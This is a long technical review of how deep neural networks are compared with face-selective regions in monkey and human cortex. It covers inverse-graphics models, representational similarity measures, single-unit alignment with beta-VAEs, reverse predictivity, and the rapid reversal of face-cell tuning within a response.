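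Their account predicts mirror-symmetric tuning to symmetrical objects other than faces in neighbouring parts of cortex. *Keypoint-based modeling reveals fine-grained body pose tuning in superior temporal sulcus neurons*, a study of cells that respond to bodies, gives this some support. For the more anterior cells, a model with mirror-symmetric view tuning predicted responses better on average than one based on the two-dimensional positions of body parts. But a three-dimensional model without that symmetry also predicted responses better than the two-dimensional one, so the result does not clearly confirm the prediction.

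### A network that inverts computer graphics

Another approach is to train a network on a different task, rather than look for a better layer in a recognition network. *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing* (Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues, 2020) starts from a graphics program that draws faces in stages. The program picks a three-dimensional shape, a surface texture, a head pose and a lighting direction. From these it computes the visible surface, including which way each point faces and how much light it reflects, and then the picture. The network learns to reverse these steps. It isolates the face, passes it through convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and ends in a layer that estimates shape, texture, pose and lighting. An extra layer after that identifies familiar people.

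Yildirim and colleagues compared the inverse-graphics network and VGG with Freiwald and Tsao's recordings, using seven of the eight head orientations. They described each patch and each layer as a mixture of three pure patterns: view tuning, mirror symmetry and identity tuning. Across the three stages of processing, the correlation with the monkey's mixtures was 0.96 for the inverse-graphics network and 0.36 for VGG. The inverse-graphics network's last convolutional layer was most like ML and MF, its next layer most like AL and its final layer most like AM. VGG's layers were less sensitive to changes of view than the cells were, and none of them fitted AL better than it fitted the other patches. VGG's two fully connected layers were almost indistinguishable from each other.

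Their explanation for VGG's missing stage is that a person's identity is already "almost linearly decodable" from its last convolutional layer, so VGG doesn't need an intermediate step like AL. The inverse-graphics network needs a further nonlinear step to turn a description of the visible surface into a three-dimensional face. If that is right, the early and easy decoding of identity is one way the recognition network differs from the monkey brain. Chang and colleagues found that recognition networks respond too little to lighting, which also suggests that these networks discard information the face patches keep.

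The network also suggests a specific function for ML, which is to represent visible surfaces. The similarities between pictures in ML and MF resembled those in the visible-surface description more than those in the raw pixels or the isolated face.

The correlation of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only nine numbers, one for each of three ideal patterns at each of three stages. Farzmahdi and colleagues also object to comparing populations with ideal patterns, since a population can depart from them for reasons unrelated to mirror symmetry. They regard the inverse-graphics network as a special case of their own account, because it too pools features learned from symmetrical objects. If they are right, AL-like tuning is not specific evidence for inverse graphics. The comparison with cells uses the experiment on view and identity. The cartoon and contrast experiments,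 on which ordinary networks did worst, would be a harder test of whether the inverse-graphics network explains ML.

### Newer tests

*Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared inverse graphics with other training goals more evenly, although against human judgements rather than the responses of cells. Its six networks had the same architecture but were trained differently. Two learned to identify people and two learned to reconstruct faces, with one of each pair trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces. The fifth learned to classify objects, and the sixth learned to recover the settings of a graphics program. The human judgements came from 864 people, who ranked pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked.

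With randomly chosen frontal synthetic faces, no network predicted the rankings significantly better than any other. Guo and colleagues therefore also searched for pairs of faces on which the networks' predictions differed. On these pairs, the inverse-graphics network did clearly better than the two other networks trained on synthetic faces, and it was one of the two best when the heads also turned. With realistic faces, it did worse than the networks trained to identify people from photographs or to classify objects. This may be because it was trained only on synthetic faces, rather than because of its training goal. Random faces did not separate these very different networks, which is a good reason to distrust a match obtained with such faces, including a match in decoding.

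A recent comparison with cells suggests that the upper layers of current networks are also an imperfect match. In *Representations of facial features and surface quality in monkey area TE*, Shioya, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) recorded 426 cells in three monkeys from TE, the central and anterior part of inferotemporal cortex. They showed human and monkey faces with different expressions, either unaltered, with more or less gloss, or with the skin's texture replaced by fabric. They measured the distances between average responses to different expressions, identities and surfaces, and expressed each as a share of the total. For human faces, surface accounted for 0.43 to 0.52 of the total in the monkeys and 0.58 to 0.69 in four networks trained on ordinary object photographs, including a vision transformer. Training on repainted photographs, which should discourage reliance on texture, lowered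 the share to 0.54 in one of three networks but hardly changed it in the other two.

Shioya and colleagues used only each network's final classifying layer, so an earlier layer might fit better, and none of the networks had trained on faces specifically. Their recordings are perhaps more useful for showing how electrode position could affect the results. With monkey faces and without the fabric versions, surface accounted for 0.17 and 0.26 of the total in the two monkeys with electrodes in anterior TE, but 0.40 in the third, whose electrodes were further back. Shioya and colleagues think this gap is more likely due to the recording sites than to differences between the animals. Face patches are much smaller than TE, but if tuning varies within them in a similar way, the best-matching layer could depend on where in the patch the electrode was placed.

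## Measures of similarity, from loose to strict

Tuning experiments compare a network with cortex one property at a time. Many researchers instead show both systems the same images and summarize how similar all their responses are with a single number. The measures differ mainly in what they ignore. A loose measure gives two populations a perfect score even if reproducing each cell's responses requires combining the responses of many units, while a strict one requires individual units to match individual cells. A high score on a loose measure is evidence that the two systems contain the same information, but only a stricter measure can show that they hold it in the same form.

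### What each measure ignores

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested most of the measures in common use, and most of the definitions below follow theirs. Let *X* be a table of one system's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let *Y* be the corresponding table for the other system. Each column has its average subtracted.

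*Linear predictivity* looks for the weights *L* that best predict one table from the other:

$$\min_{L}\ \lVert Y - XL \rVert^2$$

The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new images, averaged over the columns of *Y*. This is a stricter test than decoding identity, because *X* has to predict everything that drives the responses in *Y*, including lighting and pose. But *L* can be any table of weights, so the score is as insensitive to arrangement as a linear decoder's. Canonical correlation analysis is looser still, because it freely mixes the responses of both systems to find the mixtures that correlate best.

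*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) involves no fitting. For each system, the experimenter makes a table *D* of how differently the system responds to each pair of images, then correlates the two tables:

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}(D_X, D_Y)$$

Some of the comparisons between network layers and face patches described earlier were of this kind. If *D* contains ordinary distances, rotating the responses leaves it unchanged, because a rotation mixes the units without altering any distance. *Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also ignores rotations, and it ignores uniform changes of scale:

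$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. With suitable centring, CKA and RSA are mathematically equivalent.

*Procrustes alignment* fits a map, as linear predictivity does, but allows only rotations and reflections:

$$\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\ \lVert Y - XR \rVert^2$$

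*Soft matching* doesn't allow rotations either. It pairs the units *x*ₖ of one system with the units *y*ₗ of the other so that paired units respond as similarly as possible:

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{k,l} P_{kl}\,\lVert x_k - y_l\rVert^2$$

The entries of *P* are zero or positive, and within each system, every unit's entries add up to the same total. If the systems have equal numbers of units, the best *P* reorders the units.

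The strictest measure here is the *alignment score* used by Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They predicted each neuron's response from all of a network's units, using a form of regression called lasso that sets many weights to zero. Let *p*_dj be unit *d*'s share of the weights for neuron *j*. With *D* units in all, the neuron contributes

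$$C_j = \rho_j\Big(1 + \sum_d p_{dj}\log_D p_{dj}\Big)$$

where *ρ*ⱼ is that neuron's share of the weights for all neurons. The contributions add up to 1 if each neuron depends on only one unit, and to 0 if each depends equally on all of them.

The two-unit system from the discussion of decoding shows how these measures differ. One unit outputs the width of a face, *w*, and the other outputs the distance between the eyes, *d*. The table compares this system with three others: the same two units in reverse order, a pair that outputs *w* + *d* and *w* − *d*, and a nearly parallel pair that outputs *w* + *d* and *w* + 1.1*d*. The calculations assume no noise, and that *w* and *d* are independent, Gaussian and have equal variance.

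| Measure | Reverse order | Sum and difference | Nearly parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, with squared distances | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes alignment | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Soft matching | 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Alignment score | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Linear predictivity cannot detect either change. RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment detect the distorted distances of the nearly parallel pair but not the sum and difference, which only rotate and stretch the original responses. The two strictest measures detect both changes, but their scores differ. Each mixed unit correlates at 0.71 with one of the original units. Soft matching treats this as a partial success, while the alignment score treats it as a failure because each mixed unit depends equally on both original ones. A score of 0.71 therefore means different things on different measures.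 Soft matching also gives the two mixed pairs almost the same score, although one preserves the geometry and the other nearly flattens it.

Almudévar and Ortega proved part of this ordering in general. They score a map by the share of variance in one system that it explains from the other. If one family of maps contains another, the best score in the larger family cannot be lower, because every map in the smaller family is still available. They checked this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks. A free linear map always gave the highest score, followed by a rotation with scaling, and then by a rotation alone. The score for rotation with scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% of the variation in RSA. Experimenters can therefore say how similar two systems are only after deciding which maps to allow.

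### Separating families of networks

A measure is little help in choosing between models that all do well on it. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine varied networks with fMRI responses to 62 object images in human inferior temporal cortex (IT). After training and fitting, all nine networks predicted the IT responses well. The fitting gave a separate weight to each principal component of a network's responses, which makes RSA looser because it can stretch some directions more than others.

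Wu and colleagues tested the measures on networks whose differences they already knew. They took 35 image-recognition networks, all trained on the same large collection of photographs. Some were convolutional, some were transformers and some were hybrids, and their training used labels in some cases and not in others. Networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training formed a family. A good measure should give higher scores within families than between them. The separation is

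$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

where *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the scores.

| Measure | *d*′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| Canonical correlation, two versions | 1.55 and 1.02 |

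Among the measures that fit a map from one system to the other, separation improved as the map became stricter. But strictness wasn't the only factor, since RSA did slightly better than soft matching, which is stricter in that it ignores fewer differences between the systems.

The result matters for faces because of the likelihood ratio discussed earlier. If a measure gives high scores to pairs of networks that work quite differently, a high score between a network and a face patch is weak evidence that the two work alike. However, a measure can do well on this test by detecting any consistent difference between families, including differences that might be irrelevant to a comparison with the brain.

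Wu and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on human fMRI, using responses to 1,000 photographs in ten visual regions of four people. The same region in two people should look more alike than two different regions. Again, measures of geometry or tuning separated the regions better than looser maps did. A method that combines all the measures did far better than any single one, with a *d*′ of 12.42 for networks and 21.45 for brain regions. But it repeatedly strengthens links between close neighbours, which sharpens clusters by design, so these values are hard to compare with the others.

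### Face-selective regions in people

Most comparisons of networks with human face regions have used RSA or regression. One of them shows that decoding and geometry can favour different layers of the same network. Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, recorded from electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy. Each electrode contact picks up the combined activity of many nearby neurons. Of 8,916 contacts in 61 patients, 96 contacts in 33 patients were face-selective. The patients saw one or two of three picture sets, each with ten faces, and pressed a button when a picture repeated.

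For every pair of faces in a set, Grossman and colleagues measured the distance between the two responses across all the contacts. They then correlated these distances with the distances between the same pairs in each layer of VGG-Face, one of the six networks that Dong and colleagues later studied. The intermediate layers matched, but the early layers and the fully connected layers at the top did not. Giving the network random weights almost eliminated the match.

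They also gave the network new pictures of the people in one set, some with a different expression or haircut and some with the head turned. They could decode identity across these changes with 92% accuracy from the top layer, but with only 63% and 66% from the two layers that matched the patients' responses. An experimenter who picked the layer that best supports face recognition would have picked one whose geometry doesn't match these recordings.

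Grossman and colleagues conclude that the regions they recorded from represent what a face looks like rather than whose face it is. The evidence is indirect, because they gave the altered pictures only to the network. When its input was turned heads, the network no longer matched the patients' responses to the original pictures, but the patients' responses might have stayed the same if they had also seen the turned heads. The sample is also small, since ten faces give only 45 distances, and the match for the third set was not significant after correction for the number of layers tested. A network with the same architecture but trained to classify objects produced a similar pattern, so the match does not depend on learning to recognise faces.

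RSA can also fail to choose between models that work very differently. In the fMRI study by Carlin and Kriegeskorte, it could not separate edge filters from a face space with ramp-shaped tuning, because both explained the geometry of responses in the fusiform face area about as well as the agreement between participants allowed. A face space with bell-shaped tuning around stored faces came close to them. RSA was the strictest comparison of patterns available, but the region's average activity, a much simpler measurement, gave stronger evidence against the bell-shaped model. Average activity rose as faces became more distinctive, whereas the model predicted that it would fall.

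fMRI averages activity across many cells, which also affects RSA. Averaging exaggerates differences between faces that change the activity of the whole population, relative to differences that cancel out across cells. In Carlin and Kriegeskorte's simulations, it made the edge filters respond almost identically to left and right half profiles, although the filters themselves have no tolerance for changes of view. A match between a network and fMRI geometry may therefore be partly due to averaging.

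#### Restricting the weights

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, also used regression but restricted the weights. They trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs, without labels, to respond similarly to altered versions of the same photograph and to keep its output dimensions independent of one another. Some units became selective for faces, and others for bodies, scenes or written words. They then used the face-selective units to predict fMRI responses in face regions, allowing only positive weights and favouring solutions in which most weights were zero.

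The restriction on sign excludes some mixtures. In the two-unit system, positive weights can build *w* + *d* but not *w* − *d*, so the average correlation drops from 1 to 0.85. In the fMRI data, the units that best predicted a region under the restrictions nearly always had the same selectivity as the region. With ordinary regression, every group of selective units predicted the regions reasonably well. Scene-selective units could help predict a face region through negative weights, because the two often respond in opposite ways.

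Prince and colleagues also trained the same architecture to recognise 3,372 people. A linear classifier could then identify people absent from that training with about 84% accuracy, but the face-recognition network predicted responses in face regions less well than the general network's face-selective units did. The figures below are for FFA-1, the posterior part of the fusiform face area, averaged over eight participants.

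| Network | Correlation with responses | Correlation with geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to recognise people | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained on varied photographs, face-selective units only | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The regression could draw on every unit in a layer, which helped the face-recognition network. But the 515 test images were natural scenes, and its training images were all faces. Predicting a face region's response to natural scenes depends largely on telling how face-like they are, which face recognition does not train a network to do. The result is good evidence that a network can decode identity accurately without being a good model of FFA-1 as a whole. It doesn't show which of the two networks better predicts how FFA-1 responds to differences between faces.

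### Matching single units to single neurons

None of these studies tests whether one unit corresponds to one neuron. Higgins and colleagues did so with published recordings of 159 AM neurons in two monkeys that had looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. Their network was a beta-variational autoencoder (β-VAE), which nobody tells whose face it is seeing. An encoder compresses the picture into a small set of "latent units", and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training maximises

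$$E\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

averaged over pictures, where *x* is the picture and *z* the latent units' values. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far the latent values for a picture depart from a standard distribution in which all the units are independent. Giving this penalty a weight *β* above 1 typically pushes each latent unit towards a single, separate way in which faces vary. This is called disentangling.

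Changing one latent unit while holding the others fixed shows what it encodes. In one trained network, 11 units altered properties such as age, hairstyle or smiling. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to choose a label for each unit from 17 options. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. The units are therefore interpretable to some degree, but not unambiguously.

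#### The alignment results

Even a network whose units matched the neurons perfectly would not reach an alignment score of 1, because several AM neurons may have similar tuning. Higgins and colleagues estimated a realistic ceiling by measuring how well subsets of 10 to 50 neurons aligned with the full population. The β-VAE's scores did not differ significantly from this ceiling.

The β-VAEs' alignment scores were significantly higher than those of every alternative, including the shape-and-appearance face space, ordinary autoencoders, principal components of the pictures and the face-recognition network VGG-Face. Identity is easy to decode from VGG-Face, but its individual units match individual AM neurons less well than the β-VAEs' units do. Across 400 β-VAEs with different values of *β* and different random starting weights, alignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how well each network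 had disentangled the faces.

This is compatible with Chang and Tsao's finding that a face cell is tuned to about six dimensions of face space, because the number of dimensions depends on the coordinate system. A cell whose response varies with *w* + *d* is tuned to two dimensions if the coordinates are width and eye distance, but to one if the sum is itself a coordinate. Principal components are chosen to capture variance, so there is little reason to expect a neuron to be tuned to just one.

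In the control most relevant to the question of form, Higgins and colleagues used artificial neurons, each a weighted sum of the real neurons' responses with random positive weights. A linear decoder can generally still recover the information after such mixing, apart from the effects of noise. But alignment dropped sharply, almost to the level of random units matched to the β-VAE for sparseness. The β-VAE's units therefore match the recorded neurons much better than they match these mixtures, a difference that linear predictivity is designed to be insensitive to.

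The mixing was severe, though. Even if the original neurons were all uncorrelated, two artificial neurons would have a correlation of about 0.64 (2/π), because both average the whole population with positive weights. Randomly rotating the responses would be a gentler control, since it leaves all the distances between faces unchanged. If alignment also fell after rotation, the result would more clearly concern the individual neurons' axes rather than the loss of diversity among neurons.

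#### Faces from twelve neurons

Higgins and colleagues next used the match to reconstruct 62 faces that the monkeys had seen but the β-VAE had not. They paired every latent unit with a different neuron, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall correlation. They fitted a line to each pair to predict the unit's value from the neuron's response, and the β-VAE's decoder turned the predicted values into a picture.

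The β-VAE needed only 12 neurons to produce recognisable faces, while the ordinary and variational autoencoders used for comparison needed 30 and 27. When 300 people ranked the pictures, the rankings of the β-VAE and the variational autoencoder did not differ significantly, but both differed significantly from those of the ordinary autoencoder. The β-VAE therefore improved on the variational autoencoder by using fewer neurons, not by producing visibly better pictures.

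This test is much stricter than ordinary linear decoding, in which every estimate can combine all the neurons. But the decoder had learned from 2,100 faces what faces generally look like, so it could fill in plausible details that the neurons did not supply. The twelve numbers therefore need not contain everything in the picture.

#### Limits of the match

The alignment score can be high even when the units explain little of the neurons' activity, because a neuron that no unit can predict has no effect on the score. Only about 10% of the neurons had a single β-VAE unit that explained more than half as much of their variance as all 50 dimensions of the shape-and-appearance space together, so the correspondence is only partial for most neurons.

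The score can also be too high for networks with few active units. If *D* counts all 50 latent units and only 11 carry information, a neuron that depends equally on those 11 gets about 0.39 for concentration instead of 0. The random units matched for sparseness are a sensible control for this, and they scored lower than the β-VAE.

The β-VAE also recovered only some of the dimensions on which faces vary, and it contained less information overall than most of the alternatives. Higgins and colleagues attribute this partly to the small training set, since the same kind of network recovered at least twice as many dimensions from a more suitable dataset. The result is the best evidence discussed so far that some AM neurons share individual axes with a learned network, but it applies only to frontal, centred, grey, evenly lit faces without strong expressions. Testing whether the same pairs of units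 and neurons still match when the head turns would be especially informative, because tolerance of view distinguishes AM from the earlier patches.

### Predicting units from neurons

Comparisons usually test how well a network predicts brain responses, so they can miss information that the network has and the brain lacks. Suppose a network has three units, for face width, eye distance and lighting, while a brain region has two neurons, for width and eye distance. The network predicts both neurons perfectly. In the other direction, the neurons predict two of the units perfectly and the third not at all, so the average correlation is 0.67.

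In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) use this second direction to compare networks with macaque inferotemporal cortex. They found that mappings are asymmetric between networks and the brain but symmetric between two monkeys. They call the units that a network shares with the neurons "common" and the rest "unique". The common units are also relevant to behaviour and generalise across species.

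The calculation resembles ordinary linear predictivity. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) fits a regression from the neurons to each unit and corrects the correlation *r* between predicted and actual responses for the reliability of both:

$$\text{explained variance} = 100 \times \left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{q_1 q_2}}\right)^2$$

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ measure how consistent each set of responses is across two halves of the data. Averaging over units gives the reverse score. The 20% of units that the neurons predict best count as common, and the 20% they predict worst count as unique.

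A low reverse score is hard to interpret with confidence because an electrode samples a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region, while the experimenter can read every unit in a network layer. Some units may look unique only because the experimenter did not record the neurons that share their information. The symmetry between monkeys supports the method, but both sides of that comparison are samples of neurons. Muzellec and Kar also report that the number of feature dimensions affects the reverse score.

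The β-VAE looks better in the reverse direction than in the usual one. It explained less of the AM neurons' variance than many of the alternatives did, but the neurons explained more of the variance in its units than in those of any alternative except the ordinary autoencoder. The β-VAE therefore contains relatively little information that AM lacks, although it omits much of what AM encodes. For recognition networks that discard lighting, the usual direction should reveal the problem, because the neurons have information that the units don't. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also maps in both directions, as one would between two animals.

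Regression in both directions can still miss differences in how single units encode information. For example, the sum-and-difference pair and the separate pair predict each other perfectly. Reverse predictivity tests more thoroughly whether two systems contain the same information, but it cannot replace a comparison of single units.

### One function, many representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses linear networks with one middle layer to explain why two systems can perform the same task with different internal responses, and what might make those responses converge. An input *x* produces middle-layer responses *h* = *W*₁*x* and an output *W*₂*h*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ changes the middle-layer responses but not the output. This is the earlier mixing argument about decoders, with the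 decoder now part of the network.

The middle layer can also respond to features of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel their effect. To show how little the task constrains these responses, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the middle layer's responses, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant. The network still performed its original task perfectly.

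They then moved the weights at random among perfect solutions and compared the middle layers. Linear predictivity depended mainly on the type of solution and only slightly on whether two networks performed the same function. A middle layer full of irrelevant information could predict the responses of a network with a different function quite well. RSA scores between such layers changed unpredictably even when the function stayed the same. Neither measure is a reliable test of shared function unless something restricts the solutions.

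Noise in the weights could be that restriction. If the weights are slightly wrong, and the noise is suitably scaled, the expected error over *P* inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert H\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right)$$

where *H* contains all the middle-layer responses and *c* is constant. An error in an output weight does more damage if it acts on a large response, and an error in an input weight does more damage if a large output weight follows it. The best solutions therefore keep both small, which eliminates irrelevant responses. It also counts against codes like the nearly parallel pair, from which eye distance can be recovered only with weights of ten. Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect, and neither does the need to perform well on new data.

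Solutions that minimise this error all have the same geometry, but any rotation of the middle layer is equally good. Two noise-resistant networks trained on the same task should therefore match on RSA, though their individual units may have nothing in common. A shared task and unreliable connections could produce a match in geometry without any further resemblance, which makes such a match less surprising. The match between β-VAE units and AM neurons needs another explanation, because noise in the weights does not favour one set of axes over another.

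These theorems cover linear networks with one middle layer, whereas the face patches are nonlinear and more complex. Braun and colleagues found the same freedom in a network with ReLU units that classified handwritten digits. They could reshape its middle layer into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training images. Noise in the weights generally favoured compact solutions there too, although duplicated units did comparatively well because their errors partly averaged out.

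#### Fine tasks and coarse tasks

How much a match can show also depends on the task tested. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the one-way rule described earlier for whole images also holds between tasks. Two systems with the same information about a face's exact coordinates must agree on whether the face is wide or narrow, but they can agree on that and still differ on the coordinates. With a restricted decoder, such as a linear one, the rule holds only if the decoder can also compute the coarser property from the detailed one.

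Almudévar and Ortega tested the rule by "stitching" networks. They fed the responses of one network's layer through a fitted map into the remaining layers of another, then measured how much of its accuracy the second network kept. On photographs in 100 categories, grouped into 20 broader ones, networks almost always appeared more alike when tested on the 20 categories than on the 100, although each network's responses were the same in both tests. Layers that could not reconstruct each other's responses well also often scored high on this test.

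For faces, the tasks from finest to coarsest are recovering coordinates, recognizing identity, and distinguishing faces from other objects. If success at a finer task would guarantee success at a coarser one, then failure at the coarser task rules out a match at the finer one, provided the failure is measured reliably and with a suitable decoder.

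## How the macaque face code changes within a single response

The similarity measures in the previous section compare tables with one number per cell for each image. For a neuron, that number is usually an average over time. Chang and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, so their counts could not show whether tuning changed within that period. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, by Yuelin Shi and colleagues (2026), divides the response into 20-millisecond windows. About 100 milliseconds after a face appears, most face cells reverse their tuning to the main dimensions on which images differ, and a linear decoder fitted to responses before the reversal fails on responses after it.

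### Separate axes for faces and objects

The experiment began as a test of whether face cells have a special code for faces. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues had found that a cell's responses to non-face objects predict how strongly it prefers faces. If face cells only measure general visual features, mapping a cell with faces or with objects should give the same axis.

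Shi and colleagues recorded from three macaques, one in ML, one in AM and one in both. Their probes had 4,416 contacts, could record from 384 of them at a time, and picked up many cells at once. The monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot while grey images appeared for 150 milliseconds each, 150 milliseconds apart. The main set had 1,525 human faces and 1,392 objects, although one monkey saw only 1,050 faces. The ML figures below come from 151 face-selective cells in one monkey, and the other monkey's ML cells gave similar results.

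The coordinates came from AlexNet, the object-recognition network. Shi and colleagues took the 4,096 responses of its first fully connected layer, fc6, and reduced them to 60 dimensions by principal components analysis. They then used regression to find the 60 weights that best predicted each cell's responses to objects, and another 60 for its responses to faces. Regression avoids the bias that probably spoiled the axis model in Dong and colleagues' networks.

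When responses were averaged from 50 to 220 milliseconds, the object axes of different cells mostly pointed the same way, towards the part of the space where faces lie. Their directions in the first two dimensions had a standard deviation of 37 degrees. The face axes of the same cells pointed in all directions, with a standard deviation of 82 degrees. Neither axis explained any of the variance in a cell's responses to the other kind of image.

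Shi and colleagues tested whether a poor fit could have produced this result by running the same analysis on the 126 most face-selective units of fc6. Faces and objects occupy different parts of the space, so a line fitted in one part may extrapolate badly to another even if the cell has a single axis. The fc6 units have one axis by construction, because the space comes from their own layer. Their face and object axes were correlated, so the method can find a shared axis when there is one.

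### The reversal

In the 20-millisecond windows, a cell's object axis settled about 60 milliseconds after the image appeared and then did not change. Its face axis pointed in much the same direction between 50 and 100 milliseconds. The correlation between the two axes then turned negative, soon after the cells' average response to faces peaked at 93 milliseconds. In the first two dimensions of the space, 62% of ML cells clearly reversed their tuning to faces, as did 57% of AM cells, which reversed later. The change took less than 20 milliseconds and happened at about the same time across the population. In Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, Shi compares a cell's axis to a ruler, so the cell in effect measures the same face with two rulers in quick succession.

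Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detection to discrimination. The early axis points from objects towards faces, so a strong response along it is good evidence that the image is a face. But every face scores highly on that axis, so it is poor at telling people apart. Reversing the axis suppresses what faces have in common. *Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning* had already reported a similar effect in ML, AM and AF, where cells' sustained responses to average-looking faces fell after the initial burst.

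The reversal can also be used to test what counts as a face for these cells. If most cells reverse their axes during the response to a face, those that respond most in the early window should respond relatively little in the later one. Shi and colleagues tested single images by correlating the population's response at 60–80 milliseconds with its response at 100–120 milliseconds. Human and monkey faces produced a clear reversal, dog faces produced mixed results, and objects that merely look like faces produced a weaker effect. Many cells outside the face patches also changed their axes for the images they preferred, though less consistently, so the switch may not be unique to faces.

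The monkeys only looked at a spot, which limits what we can conclude about the purpose of the switch. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort suggests that the switch could equally be a change in perceptual organisation or in conscious experience. Shi replies that these could describe the same event at different levels.

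### New tuning to individual features

Shi and colleagues tested whether cells gained new tuning or only changed the sign of their responses. They built a second 60-dimensional space from AlexNet's responses to faces alone, which emphasises differences between people, and compared each cell's axis at 80–100 milliseconds with its axis at 120–140. The weights tended to have opposite signs in the first few dimensions and were not positively correlated in dimensions 6 to 60, so cells had lost some of their fine tuning and gained other tuning. One cell became sensitive to a direction that ran from close-set eyes and a sharp chin to wide-set eyes and a round chin. The new axes stayed fairly stable up to 160–180 milliseconds. Face coordinates from a network trained to recognise people gave similar results, so the change does not depend on AlexNet.

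The later responses to faces also spread over more dimensions than the early ones. Explaining 90% of the variance took 79 principal components for the early responses and 91 for the later ones. This is only modest evidence for richer tuning, because noise could account for part of the rise. Noise also spreads over many dimensions, and the responses may be noisier after the initial peak, when cells fire less.

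In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues made 2,000 faces with Chang and Tsao's 50-dimensional face model. They used only five combinations of values for the ten main coordinates (the first five for shape and the first five for appearance), with 400 faces for each combination. Faces with the same combination differed only in the remaining 40 coordinates. The neural population still distinguished faces better later in the response, which a change confined to the ten main coordinates would not explain.

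### Decoders that fail in the other time window

Shi and colleagues next tested what a linear decoder could recover at each stage. They pooled 332 cells from ML and 154 from AM, and fitted decoders to estimate 512 features of each face. A separately trained image generator turned the estimates into a picture. One decoder used responses from 50–100 milliseconds, another from 120–170, and a third combined 25 milliseconds from each stage. For AM, all the windows were 20 milliseconds later. They trained the decoders on 1,425 faces and tested them on 100 others.

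The late and combined responses gave reasonable pictures of the faces, and the early responses gave less accurate ones. Shi and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure which of the three pictures was closest to the best the generator could produce for that face. The early window's picture was closest most often when they used few cells, but the late and combined windows did better with many cells. This score only compares the windows with each other, so it does not show how often a picture would be good enough to identify the person.

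The crossover makes sense if early responses concentrate on a few high-variance dimensions. A handful of cells can capture those dimensions and roughly represent a face's general appearance, but representing finer differences takes more cells with more varied axes. Shi and colleagues simulated early responses that used 5 dimensions and late responses that used 60, and found the same crossover.

Reconstruction failed completely when they applied the early decoder to late responses, or the late decoder to early ones. Two imaginary cells show how this can happen although each window contains the information. Let *g* be a general feature of a face, such as the roundness of its outline, and *d* the distance between its eyes, both measured from the average face. Early in the response the cells fire with

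$$r_1 = g + 0.2d, \qquad r_2 = g - 0.2d$$

and later with

$$r_1 = -g + d, \qquad r_2 = -g - d$$

Both cells have reversed their tuning to *g* and become five times as sensitive to *d*. In either window, a suitable weighted sum recovers both features exactly. A decoder that keeps its weights when the window changes gets them wrong:

| Decoder fitted to | Estimates from early responses | Estimates from late responses |
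|---|---|---|
| Early responses | *g*, *d* | −*g*, 5*d* |
| Late responses | −*g*, 0.2*d* | *g*, *d* |

The early decoder turns a round face into a narrow one and exaggerates its eye distance. If each response carries random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the early decoder estimates eye distance from early responses with an error of about 0.35, while the late decoder estimates it from late responses with an error of 0.07. So one can decode the face in both windows, but the later code is better for detail.

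An invertible mixing turns these early responses into the late ones, so a refitted decoder could not detect the change. Shi and colleagues instead kept the decoder's weights fixed, which tests whether the form of the code changes rather than whether the information is present.

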